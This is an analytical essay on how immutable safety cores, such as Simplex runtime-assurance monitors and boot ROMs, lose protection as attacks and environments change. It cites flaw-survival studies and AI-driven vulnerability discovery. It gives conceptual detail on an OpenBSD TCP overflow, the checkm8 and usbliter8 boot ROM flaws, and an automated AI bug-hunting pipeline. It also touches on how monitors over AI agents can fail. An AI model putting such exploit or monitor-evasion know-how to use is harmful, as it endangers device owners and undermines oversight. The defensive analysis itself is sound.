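# Obsolescence of an immutable safety core as exploits and environments change

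## What an immutable safety core is and what makes it obsolete

A safety core is a small trusted component that checks, limits or overrides the rest of a system. It is immutable if nobody, including its makers, can change it after deployment. In phones, the first code the chip runs is such a core, and it controls which other software can start. Aircraft, industrial plants and programs that check mathematical proofs have their own versions, and some designs for self-improving AI depend on one.

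A core is obsolete when it no longer gives the protection it was installed to provide, even if every bit of it is unchanged. In *Software Aging*, a 1994 plenary talk, the computer scientist David Parnas imagined a colleague objecting that a program is a mathematical product, and that a theorem correct 200 years ago will still be correct tomorrow. Parnas replied that this is "true but not really relevant". According to Parnas, software ages when its owners fail to modify it as needs change, and also when they modify it and damage it in the process. Freezing a core prevents that damage, but it also stops the owners from adapting the core to new needs.

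### The Simplex architecture

The clearest model of a safety core comes from control engineering, in a design called runtime assurance. A monitor checks an unverified controller while the system runs, and hands control to a verified backup when safety is at risk. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation on the subject cites a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", whose title summarizes the idea fairly well.

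The architecture has four parts: a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The last three make up the safety core. The primary controller does the useful work and can be anything, including a neural network, a large control program or a person. The backup controller is simple and does little beyond keeping the system safe. In every control cycle, the primary controller proposes a command and the monitor works out what state it would put the system in. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the switch sends the command to the machine. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

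*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The result is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. Physical systems are harder because a checker often cannot determine whether a steering command is the right one. It can determine whether the command leaves the system in a recoverable state, and Simplex accepts any command that does.

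*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system saved an F-16 fighter in May 2016. A student pilot, the primary controller in this case, lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

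The design is attractive because its safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the core again. The core therefore ends up older than the primary controller, which may go through dozens of versions while the core stays the same.

Researchers now want to apply the same arrangement to AI. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, use Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that contain large language or vision models. They think the contracts that state what each learned component assumes and delivers should have version numbers and change with the model and its surroundings, rather than stay frozen. It is less clear whether Simplex suits language-model agents, because they fail more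 from deviations in probabilistic reasoning and ignored protocols than from broken hardware or explicit logic errors. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats how to adapt Simplex to these agents as an open question.

### Why designers freeze the core, and how firmly

One reason to freeze a core is to prevent tampering, since anyone who can rewrite the checker can switch off every check. Trusted Firmware-M's *Secure boot*, part of the documentation for a widely used firmware for small Arm processors, warns that without an immutable first bootloader and key, an attacker might bypass secure boot and run arbitrary code. Freezing the core also preserves its verification, because a proof or certificate applies to one exact version of the code and part of the work must be redone after any edit. Edits can also introduce errors, and Parnas recalls early systems in which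 each correction introduced, on average, more than one new error. Finally, if owners can edit the core, the people it obstructs can pressure them into loosening it. During the development of Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. Freezing the code only partly solves this problem, because the system has an off switch, which Hobbs and colleagues credit with helping to win the pilots' trust.

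Engineers use "immutable" for several degrees of permanence. The most permanent is mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer builds into the silicon. Microchip's *Immutable ROM Code Bootloader* describes a typical case, a read-only program that runs first after every reset, checks the chip's stored settings and enforces its security policy. The manufacturer can change such a program only by making a new chip. Some designers have little choice but to use ROM, because a device may need a driver before it can read its flash memory or may have no secure flash on the chip, as Coles explains in *BL1 Immutable bootloader*. Others choose ROM because their security model requires an immutable root of trust, the component whose correctness every later security check relies on.

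One-time-programmable fuses are on-chip bits that a manufacturer can set once and never reset. They usually hold keys and settings, and the code that reads them is stored elsewhere. Only set bits are permanent, and a blank bit may still be programmable years later.

Write-protected flash is weaker still, because the memory is rewritable and stays constant only while a hardware lock protects it. STMicroelectronics' *TF-M Overview* calls the company's secure boot code immutable only if the chip's protections are correctly activated, and makes the customer responsible for activating them. The same code can therefore be immutable on one device and not on another. The company's *Secure Boot for STM32H5* describes an immutable first stage and an optional second stage that device makers can update later.

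The weakest form of immutability is code that is fixed only by policy or habit. An airline regulator's certificate, an operator's change-control rule or plain neglect can keep a program unchanged for decades without any lock. The Boeing 777 has a secondary flight controller that uses control laws from the older 747, which Sha notes had by then been in use for over 25 years. Their age was attractive because it meant engineers understood them well. Other software stays old because it is hard to replace. In the notice for a talk, *(In)Security in Home Embedded Devices* (2014), the programmer Jim Gettys complained that home routers have this problem, since drivers supplied without source code tie a device to system software that is often many years old. The US standards institute NIST also observes that device owners may rarely or never update their firmware. Such code is not strictly immutable,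 since somebody could in principle change it, but until then it ages just as a ROM does.

### A guarantee with conditions

The makers of a core can establish only that core C meets specification S if assumptions A hold. The specification states exactly what the core must guarantee. The assumptions are the conditions on hardware, surroundings and attackers under which the makers established that guarantee.

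The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, is a good example because its developers publish the assumptions its proof depends on. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about those assumptions instead. *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among others, that some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors are correct. About 1,200 lines of boot code also fall outside the proof. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, and no device may overwrite the kernel through direct access to memory. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model contains every channel through which information could escape, which is known to be false because the model leaves out timing. That proof remains valid, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model.

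Simplex has similar conditions. Hobbs and colleagues state that the safety guarantees are invalid when the real system differs significantly from its mathematical model. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the safety controller and the decision module must also execute correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the underlying operating system is enough to void the guarantee.

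From the conditional one can derive the ways in which an unchanged core fails. Suppose that people need a certain protection at time t. The core's guarantee secures it if three statements are true:

1. If A holds, C meets S.
2. A holds at time t.
3. Meeting S is enough to give the protection needed at time t.

If the protection is missing, at least one of these statements is false. The first does not depend on time, so with C, A and S fixed, it is either always true or always false. The other two describe the world at time t, so they can become false while C stays the same.

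When the first statement is false, C never met S. The core has had a latent flaw, an error present since deployment that nobody has yet found. For example, a design mistake may let a padlock open when it is tapped sharply on one side, and its owner may trust it for ten years before a thief tries the tap. Flaws in boot ROMs, which no update can remove from chips already sold, are also latent flaws.

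The second statement fails when the world changes and the assumptions no longer hold. For example, a stair gate keeps a toddler off the stairs on the assumption that the toddler cannot climb. Once the child can climb over it, the gate no longer does this, even though it is still intact.

In the remaining case, the core works and the assumptions hold, but S is no longer the right requirement. A smoke alarm still goes off whenever there is smoke, as specified, but the family has since installed a gas boiler and also needs a warning of carbon monoxide. Parnas gave an example from his own experience of a program written in 1960 that would still do its job perfectly on a Bendix computer, but that nobody would want.

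The distinction between the last two cases depends partly on which assumptions the designer wrote down. If the alarm's designer had included "no gas appliances in the house" in A, the boiler would have broken an assumption. Distinguishing latent flaws from the other cases matters more in practice, because better verification before deployment can catch latent flaws, while no proof about C can prevent later changes such as a child learning to climb.

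### Do unmaintained systems become more vulnerable?

In September 2014, subscribers to a mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), whose members run much of the internet's equipment, argued over whether an unchanged system can get worse. The argument started because Gettys, citing research on how soon attackers find flaws in old code, had written in the notice for his talk that "unmaintained systems become more vulnerable, with time".

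Keith Medcalf, a subscriber, called this impossible. In the version Medcalf (2014) defended over the following days, a system has a "vulnerability profile" that dates from its commissioning, and only a change to the system can create or remove a vulnerability. Medcalf had kept a machine with an early version of Linux running for many years, and argued that such a machine could not acquire a flaw in its fifth year that it lacked in its first. A faster network connection might make an attack more likely but would not create a vulnerability. Another subscriber objected that a program can become open to attack because someone has updated a library beside it. Medcalf answered that in that case the system had changed.

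William Herrin (2014) thought that Medcalf had refuted a claim Gettys didn't make. Herrin agreed that it would be absurd to say old systems develop more vulnerabilities, but Gettys had said that they become more vulnerable, and they do, because the rest of the world learns how to attack them. Kenneth Finnegan similarly argued that a system's "threat profile" changes as exploits become better known. Medcalf conceded to Herrin that existing flaws "become more likely to be exploited over time" if nobody has mitigated them. When Valdis Kletnieks suggested that an updated kit of ready-made exploits in attackers' hands also counts as a change, Medcalf called the kit an externality, which affects the odds of an attack but not the flaws themselves.

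The two sides were measuring different things, and a little notation separates them. Let V be the set of flaws in the system, K(t) the set of flaws that some attacker knows how to use at time t, and M(t) the set of flaws that outside protections such as firewalls put out of reach. The flaws that can actually do harm at time t are then

E(t) = (V ∩ K(t)) \ M(t),

that is, those that are present and known, minus those that are blocked. Medcalf was right about V, which is constant for an unchanged system. Gettys, Herrin and Finnegan were right about E(t). Knowledge of attacks accumulates and seldom disappears, so E(t) tends to grow unless somebody extends the protections at the same pace. Medcalf also maintained that Windows XP became more secure once Microsoft stopped supporting it, because its profile no longer moved. The notation shows what is wrong with that. The end of support stops V from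 changing but does not make it any smaller, and K(t) goes on growing.

Medcalf's better argument is that an operator can mitigate flaws without knowing what they are. Disabling a router's web server deals with every flaw in it, known or unknown, and Medcalf regarded a later patch for that server as all risk and no benefit. If M(t) covers all of V from the start, E(t) stays empty whatever attackers learn. Disabling whatever is not needed is sound advice for anyone in charge of a core that cannot be repaired, because M(t) is the only term they can still change. It does not help with the functions the core has to perform, since nobody can disable those.

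It also relies on the protections staying in place. Jimmy Hess (2014) described an application with a flaw that attackers can reach only through one network port. The firewall blocks the port, so the application passes its tests. A few years later, someone replaces the firewall with a router that leaves the port open. Medcalf could reply that the system has changed, but then the "system" must include the firewall and the network. Hess argued that it must also include the attackers' brains, because a newly discovered trick would count as a change too.

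An immutable core rules out this escape, because C is exactly the part that nobody can change. A includes the firewall and much of what attackers can do, in the form of the threat model, which lists the attackers and abilities that the core was designed to resist. If a new trick uses only abilities on that list, C had a latent flaw. If it needs an ability that the designers had ruled out, C may still meet its specification under A, but A has become false.

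## How quickly flaws are found in code that never changes

A frozen core keeps the same flaws as long as it is in use, so its resistance to attack depends partly on how long those flaws stay unknown. Researchers have measured how long flaws stay unknown in ordinary software, mainly operating systems, browsers and servers. Their results need some adjustment to apply to an immutable core, because owners of ordinary software usually repair a flaw once they learn of it.

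### The honeymoon after release

Programmers generally find bugs fastest just after a release, while the easy ones are still there, and more slowly later. If security flaws followed the same pattern, a core that had survived its first few years would be fairly safe. Clark, Frei and colleagues tested this in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) on 700 releases of 38 popular products. They collected more than 30,000 exploitable flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second.

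Clark and colleagues call the time from a software release to the discovery of its first vulnerability the honeymoon. In 431 of the 700 releases (62%), the honeymoon was longer than the time between the first and second discoveries. Its median length was 110 days, with a range from one day to over three years. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

These figures show a real but moderate effect. If flaws turned up at random and at a steady rate, the median ratio would be about 1, and the first wait would be longer in about half of the releases. A ratio of 1.54 would fit discovery becoming about 54% faster after somebody found the first flaw. The first wait would then be longer in 61% of releases, which is close to the observed 62%.

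Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon to the time attackers need to learn how a program works. Their best evidence comes from code carried over from earlier versions. Some 77% of the first flaws also affected at least one earlier version, where they had gone unreported, so they were probably not easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was also almost twice as high for flaws new to a release as for inherited ones. Access to the source code seems to matter less than expected, since the median honeymoon was slightly longer for open-source releases (115 days) than for closed ones (98 days).

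The reason the second flaw is found sooner is less certain. It may resemble the first, or the tools built to find the first may make the second easier to find. News of a flaw may also attract other attackers. Clark and colleagues left these explanations for later work.

Clark and colleagues count familiarity as a reason against reusing old code, whereas designers of safety cores often prefer old code because engineers understand it well, as with the 747 control laws in the Boeing 777. If a core faces attackers, they can also come to understand the code, and they have the most time to do so if it never changes. The 110-day figure may not hold for such a core, however, because the study covers popular products that many people examine. An obscure controller may have a much longer honeymoon simply because nobody has looked at it.

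### Why old code can become safer

There is also evidence that code becomes more secure with age. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. The study covered seven and a half years and fifteen versions, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998, and traced each of 140 reported flaws back to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, which helps explain why so many of the flaws were that old.

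Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model from reliability engineering, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the expected rate had dropped from one report every 20 days to one every 42 days. They also estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end of the study. But half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find.

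Ozment and Schechter's finding that OpenBSD became less vulnerable over time contradicted earlier work. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stays constant over long periods. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because, if even its developers had failed to reduce the rate, less careful developers would presumably have failed too. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years and found that the system kept becoming less vulnerable, although its newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. In all such studies, a fall in reports may partly reflect a fall in effort because, as Ozment and Schechter point out, vulnerability reports do not record how many people were searching or how skilled they were.

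Even if the improvement is real, a frozen core would not improve in the same way, because OpenBSD became safer through its developers removing flaws as people found them. In the notation used earlier for the mailing-list argument, V shrank while K(t) grew. If OpenBSD had been immutable, the same discoveries would have left its users with 87 public flaws that no one could fix. The falling rate of reports would have done little to protect them, because attackers need only one flaw that works and would already have had dozens.

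### How long a flaw stays hidden

Knowing how long an individual flaw survives is more useful for estimating the risk to a core. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured this in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* for 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. Starting with 5,914 catalogued flaws, they counted the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it. They had reliable records of both dates for 1,171 flaws. For most of the others, they estimated when the flaw was introduced from the history of the affected lines, after checking this method against the reliable records.

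The average lifetime of a flaw was 1,501 days, or about four years, and project averages ranged from about two years in the browser Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, as they would if flaws were discovered at a constant rate. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant link between the type of a flaw and its lifetime within a given project. Their results are consistent with people finding flaws in random order.

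The four-year average is probably too low, because the sample contains only flaws that had been found and fixed by 2022. It leaves out flaws that were still hidden then, including the longest-lived ones.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) avoided part of this problem in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* because they had access to flaws that were still secret. A private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave them data on 207 exploits (pieces of code that use a flaw to attack a system) from 2002 to 2016. For 127 of these, they estimated how long the underlying flaw stays unknown to the public after BUSBY finds it. They used methods from medical survival studies, which can account for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

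The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The risk of discovery appeared roughly constant over time, as in the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues. In a separate calculation, Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed a median of 5.76% of the group's flaws in a year. None of the characteristics they tested, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was open, clearly predicted whether an exploit would last a short or a long time.

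In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart call 13 flaws "immortal" because they are in products that the vendor no longer maintains. These are the closest match to flaws in an immutable core, but Ablon and Bogart left them out of the survival analysis because its methods assume that every subject can eventually die. Several exploit developers also told the researchers that most exploits stop working because of code churn, in which a routine revision happens to remove the flaw. Frozen code is never revised, so an exploit against it does not expire in this way.

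The study also shows that a clean public record is weak evidence that code is secure. The flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of nearly seven years while at least one group outside the vendor had an exploit for them. K(t) contains every flaw that some attacker can use, and published databases list only some of them.

### A simple survival model

A constant rate of discovery leads to a simple formula. Suppose that a core has N latent flaws and that outsiders find each of them independently at a rate of r per year. The probability that a particular flaw is still unknown after T years is exp(−rT). The probability that all N are still unknown is the product of N such terms:

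P(no known flaw after T years) = exp(−NrT).

In an example with invented numbers, a core has three flaws, each discovered at a rate of 0.02 per year, and a service life of 20 years. The probability that it retires with all three still undiscovered is exp(−3 × 0.02 × 20) = exp(−1.2), or about 30%.

If the rate changes during the core's life, rT becomes the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose r rises tenfold after year 10, to 0.2. Over 20 years, the sum for each flaw is 10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.2, so the exponent for three flaws is 6.6. The probability that none is found falls from 30% to about 0.1%. A change in other people's tools could cause this drop even if the designers made no other mistakes. If a search before release had removed two of the three flaws, the probability would be exp(−2.2), or about 11%.

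The invented rate of 0.02 per year is lower than the rates from the studies, so it makes the core look safer. An average life of 6.9 years, as in the RAND data, corresponds to a rate of about 0.14 per year, and a yearly discovery rate of 5.76% corresponds to about 0.06. At those rates, a single flaw would have a 6% to 30% chance of staying out of public view for 20 years. Most of the software in the RAND data probably attracts more attention than an industrial controller does, so the right rate for a particular core could well be lower, but these studies aren't enough to determine it.

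The same formula shows why a long period without a discovered flaw is weak evidence that a core is sound. Suppose the owner initially thinks the core is equally likely to have three flaws or none. At a rate of 0.02, a core with three flaws has a 55% chance of going ten years without a discovery. After ten such years, the owner should therefore lower the probability of three flaws only from 50% to about 35%. Those years are also no evidence of what r will be in year 11.

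The model assumes that flaws are found independently of one another and are equally hard to find. Both assumptions are only roughly true. If finding one flaw helps people find the next, as the honeymoon data suggest, discoveries will come in clusters. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, the hard ones will survive longer than the formula predicts. A core can then look better than it is for a long time, until somebody invents a method that makes those flaws easier to find.

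### How AI has raised the rate of discovery

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with unusual ability in computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the model search well-known software for flaws and describe the results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Developers added the flawed code in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study begins, so the flaw went unnoticed for nearly all of the 22 years that Shi and colleagues examined.

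The flaw was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses. A receiving computer can tell the sender which ranges of data have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could report a start about two billion positions away from the real data. This overflowed the 32-bit arithmetic that compares positions, so the start appeared to be both below the gap and above the last byte received. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. An attacker could do this to any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

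Each half of this flaw looks harmless because the missing check normally has no effect and the faulty deletion requires a condition that seems impossible. To find the flaw, a person would have to notice both halves and see that the overflow connects them.

The search was fairly simple. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and many copies then worked in parallel on different files. Each copy read the code, guessed at a vulnerability, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report if the test confirmed it. A final copy filtered out trivial reports. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody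 could have known in advance which run would find it.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program for processing video. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world: researchers have fed it enormous numbers of randomly generated files and watched for crashes. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it, so freezing FFmpeg in 2009 would have kept this flaw harmless.

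After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit for it, and that has become faster too. In the RAND data, experts took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. In a test on known flaws in Firefox, the model produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

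The total number of real flaws is harder to establish. Anthropic (2026) publishes running counts for the open-source software its models have searched. The November counts below include findings from other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. The May counts come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
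| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 97 | 629 |

The first row is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94% of them. Many of the confirmed flaws are less serious than the model first judged. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 1,587 of these were real but only 1,094 deserved such a rating.

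Some security specialists distrust these figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a blog post from June, complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the findings and that Anthropic would not release the details. It also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. About five months into the project, the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck compared the totals with Anthropic's public ledger. It counted 202 fixed findings in 113 projects, and a larger number that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. VulnCheck also cited Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl and received five findings. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

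These objections reduce the count but don't change the conclusion much. If curl were typical and only one in five of the 5,087 reported findings were real, roughly a year of searching would still have found about a thousand real flaws. The dispute over whether Mythos Preview is better than its rivals matters even less to the owner of a frozen core, because if several models can find such flaws, more attackers will have access to one.

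It is still unclear how much r has risen. The counts do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the searched software contained, and the tenfold increase in the example above is invented. The record of fuzzing is also a reason for caution. Modern fuzzing tools came into wide use around 2016, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found no sign that memory errors, the flaws fuzzers are best at finding, had shorter lives in Linux afterwards. The tools did find thousands of bugs, but most of these never entered the catalogue of vulnerabilities, and very old flaws kept turning up for years as people improved the tools. Language models may follow the same pattern. Unlike fuzzers, though, they can read code and reason about it, which is how one of them found a flaw in FFmpeg that years of fuzzing had missed.

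Faster discovery is at least partly good for ordinary software because each finding can lead to a repair. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported findings by November, up from 6% in May, but a frozen core gets no such repairs.

### Searching the core before freezing it

One reply is that designers have the same tools as attackers and can use them first. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from these models in the long run because they can fix bugs before new code ships. The argument is particularly strong for a safety core because it is small. OpenBSD already had about ten million lines of code in 1998. If a designer spent the same $20,000 on a core of 10,000 lines, each line would get roughly a thousand times as much attention.

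The survival model gives an idea of how good the search would have to be. Suppose that it finds and removes each flaw with probability q, and that any flaw it misses accumulates a total rate of R over the core's life. Each flaw then causes no trouble if the search removes it, or if the search misses it and nobody else finds it either. For N flaws, the probability of no known flaw at retirement is

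(q + (1 − q) exp(−R))^N.

With the invented values from before, N is 3 and R is 2.2. A search that finds each flaw with a probability of 90% gives the core a 76% chance of reaching retirement without a known flaw. To raise that chance to 90%, the search must find each flaw with a probability of about 96%. As R grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving q^N, the probability that the search found every flaw. Against sufficiently capable attackers, then, the search must find even the hard flaws.

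Past searches have missed many flaws. OpenBSD's developers audited the system extensively for security before version 2.2 and repaired numerous flaws, yet people found 87 more in the next stable version over the following years. In the much smaller part of Linux that handles USB devices, a researcher reported a batch of flaws in 2017 after fuzzing it and another batch in 2019, and a different team then found more with a new technique. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude from this that calling code "already fuzzed" can be misleading, even for a small subsystem. Researchers have also found unfixable flaws in code as small as Apple's boot ROMs.

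These searches used weaker tools on larger targets, so an exhaustive search of a small core with a current model might do much better. However, the core's designers can search only until they freeze it, while attackers can keep searching with later tools. The difference between one model and the next can be large. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched programs, and a designer who had relied on Opus 4.6 would have had no warning of these.

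A search also needs a way to recognise a flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. A Simplex monitor that approves an unrecoverable command does not crash or corrupt memory. To detect that mistake, the searcher must compare the monitor's decisions with a specification of which commands are safe, and if the specification contains the same mistake, the search will miss it. r is irrelevant only if N = 0, which designers usually try to establish with mathematical proof. However, AI has found errors in proof kernels, the small programs that decide whether a proof is valid.

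## Boot ROM flaws that cannot be patched

Boot ROMs are a practical test of how well designers can find flaws in a small core before they freeze it. Manufacturers have strong reasons to search thoroughly, yet researchers have published working attacks on the boot ROMs of every iPhone from the 4S to the 11, the Nintendo Switch, the original Xbox One and a range of Qualcomm chips.

### The secure boot chain

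A boot ROM starts a chain of signature checks, known as secure boot, that protects the device. According to Apple, an iPhone's main processor runs the boot ROM as soon as the phone is switched on. The ROM uses a public key stored in it to check that Apple signed the next program, a bootloader called iBoot. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs, checks the operating system's kernel and starts it. Phones with an A9 chip or an older one have an extra bootloader between the ROM and iBoot. No earlier program checks the ROM itself, which Apple calls "implicitly trusted".

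The guarantee works like a proof by induction. The ROM is genuine because nobody can alter the silicon, and each genuine stage starts the next only if that one is genuine too, so everything that runs is genuine. This holds only if the ROM also runs as intended. An attacker who takes control of the processor while the ROM is running can skip the signature check and load an altered iBoot that does not check the kernel. That iBoot can load an altered kernel, and so on up to the apps. The attack works even if Apple's own iBoot and kernel contain no errors, because the attacker replaces them before they can check anything.

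The chip's keys are at risk for the same reason. In the Nvidia chip inside the Switch, the ROM blocks access to the fuses that hold secret keys just before it starts the next program. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) showed that an attacker who interrupts the ROM before that point can read the keys.

An immutable ROM also limits attackers, who cannot write their own code into it. The developer of an iPhone attack, quoted in iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained*, had to put the code in the chip's working memory, which a restart clears. Hackers call such an attack "tethered" because they have to connect the device to a computer and repeat the attack every time the device starts.

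In the Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm chips, attackers reached the flaws through a recovery mode, in which the ROM can accept a signed program over USB if the device's flash memory is blank or damaged. The ROM therefore has to handle data from an unknown computer before it has checked any signature. Temkin found that Nvidia's ROM read a whole command and its accompanying program into memory before verifying the signature. Medcalf's advice to disable anything unnecessary is of little use here, because without a recovery mode a failed update could leave the device permanently unusable.

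### Apple: checkm8 and usbliter8

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of seven generations of Apple chips, the A5 to the A11. Apple had used these chips in every iPhone from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, watches and Apple TVs. The previous public attack of this kind dated from 2010 and worked on the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4, according to *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (Trail of Bits, 2019).

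The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Writing for the CERT Coordination Center, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion explained that an attacker must have the phone in hand, connect it to a computer and put it into a recovery mode called DFU. The attacker can then run any code, but a restart undoes the changes. Apple's phone chips since the A7 have also included the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that manages the keys to the user's data. The data it guards stays out of reach without the owner's passcode or fingerprint.

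Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical solution and wrote that only replacing the device would guarantee immunity. Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to a phone with an A12 chip or newer. Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which had the flaw. Removing the flaw would have required a revised chip, and Trail of Bits thought this unlikely because Apple had not made one for the iPhone 4 after the 2010 attack.

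Anyone who followed this advice in 2019 bought a phone with a different unpatchable flaw. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), which a security firm published on 18 June 2026, describes an attack on the boot ROMs of the A12 and A13 chips and of the S4 and S5 chips in Apple's watches.

The flaw comes from the USB controller, which Synopsys designed. The controller writes incoming request packets directly into a buffer in memory and keeps a pointer to where the next one should go. A normal packet is eight bytes long, and the buffer has room for three. When a fourth packet arrives, the controller moves the pointer back by 24 bytes, which returns it to the start of the buffer if the first three packets were normal length. But the controller also accepts shorter packets. After a run of those, it moves the pointer back further than it had moved forward, so the pointer ends up before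 the start of the buffer. The controller then overwrites memory that the ROM is using for something else.

Apple's chips also have a memory protection unit that can restrict where the USB controller writes. Whether the controller's error does any harm depends on how each generation of boot ROM handles the pointer and this unit.

| Chip | What the boot ROM does | usbliter8 | checkm8 |
|---|---|---|---|
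| A11 (iPhone 8, X) | The USB driver resets the pointer after every packet | Safe | Exposed |
| A12 (iPhone XS, XR) | The driver does not reset the pointer, and the protection unit is in bypass mode | Exposed | Safe |
| A13 (iPhone 11) | As in the A12, but the processor also authenticates some stored addresses | Exposed | Safe |
| A14 and later | The protection unit appears to restrict the controller correctly | Safe | Safe |

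The A11's driver made the controller's mistake harmless, perhaps without its programmers knowing about the mistake. The A12 no longer had that driver behaviour, so the chip that removed the checkm8 flaw exposed another. A revision to FFmpeg had likewise made a harmless mistake dangerous.

The A14 went on sale in 2020, more than five years before Paradigm Shift published its attack. Apple may have set the protection unit correctly because it knew of the danger, or as part of an unrelated redesign. Either way, the correction reached only people who bought devices with newer chips. Sims points out in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips still running* that, at the time of publication, the iPhone 11 was the oldest iPhone that ran the current version of iOS, and Apple planned to support it for another year. An iPhone 11 owner can install every update Apple offers, but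 the phone will still start with flawed code from 2019.

The A13's extra protection made the attack harder to develop. The processor adds a cryptographic code to certain addresses in memory to detect changes to them, and Paradigm Shift needed a long series of steps to get round this. Paradigm Shift then released working code, so other attackers don't have to repeat that work. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the code runs in under two seconds once the phone is in recovery mode and connected to a small microcontroller board.

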